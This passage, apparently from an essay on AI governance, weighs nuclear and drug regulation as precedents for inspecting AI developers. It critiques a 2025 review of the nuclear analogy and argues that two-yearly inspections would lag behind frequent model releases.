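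Older industries offer better precedents here than the release-based laws do. The NRC keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and American drug companies must submit their trial plans to the government before they test drugs on people. Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a test, and few people would now dispute that a reactor needs supervision before it sells electricity.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

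Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have drawn more criticism than most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and also sets out the objections. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one use, AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, people disagree about the dangers of AI, and the technology changes quickly.

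Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases aren't closely alike. It can supply concepts, show what failed, or make bold ideas respectable enough to discuss. This is a persuasive defence of reading history, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to copy INPO, who needs to know which differences matter.

Many of the objections concern weapons and treaties, and they are weaker when the comparison is with power plants. Software may be hard to detect from abroad, but a national inspector can visit a company's offices and ask for its records. Hatz found that the works on domestic safety regulation were quite optimistic about adapting existing methods. That optimism is partly a result of how she chose them. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which may well have excluded any that found nothing useful in nuclear regulation.

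Two of the differences do matter for inspection. First, a safety case covers a stated use, but a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list. Second, INPO visits a plant about every two years, which suits a reactor that may run for decades. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an inspector who came every two years could miss several generations of models between visits.
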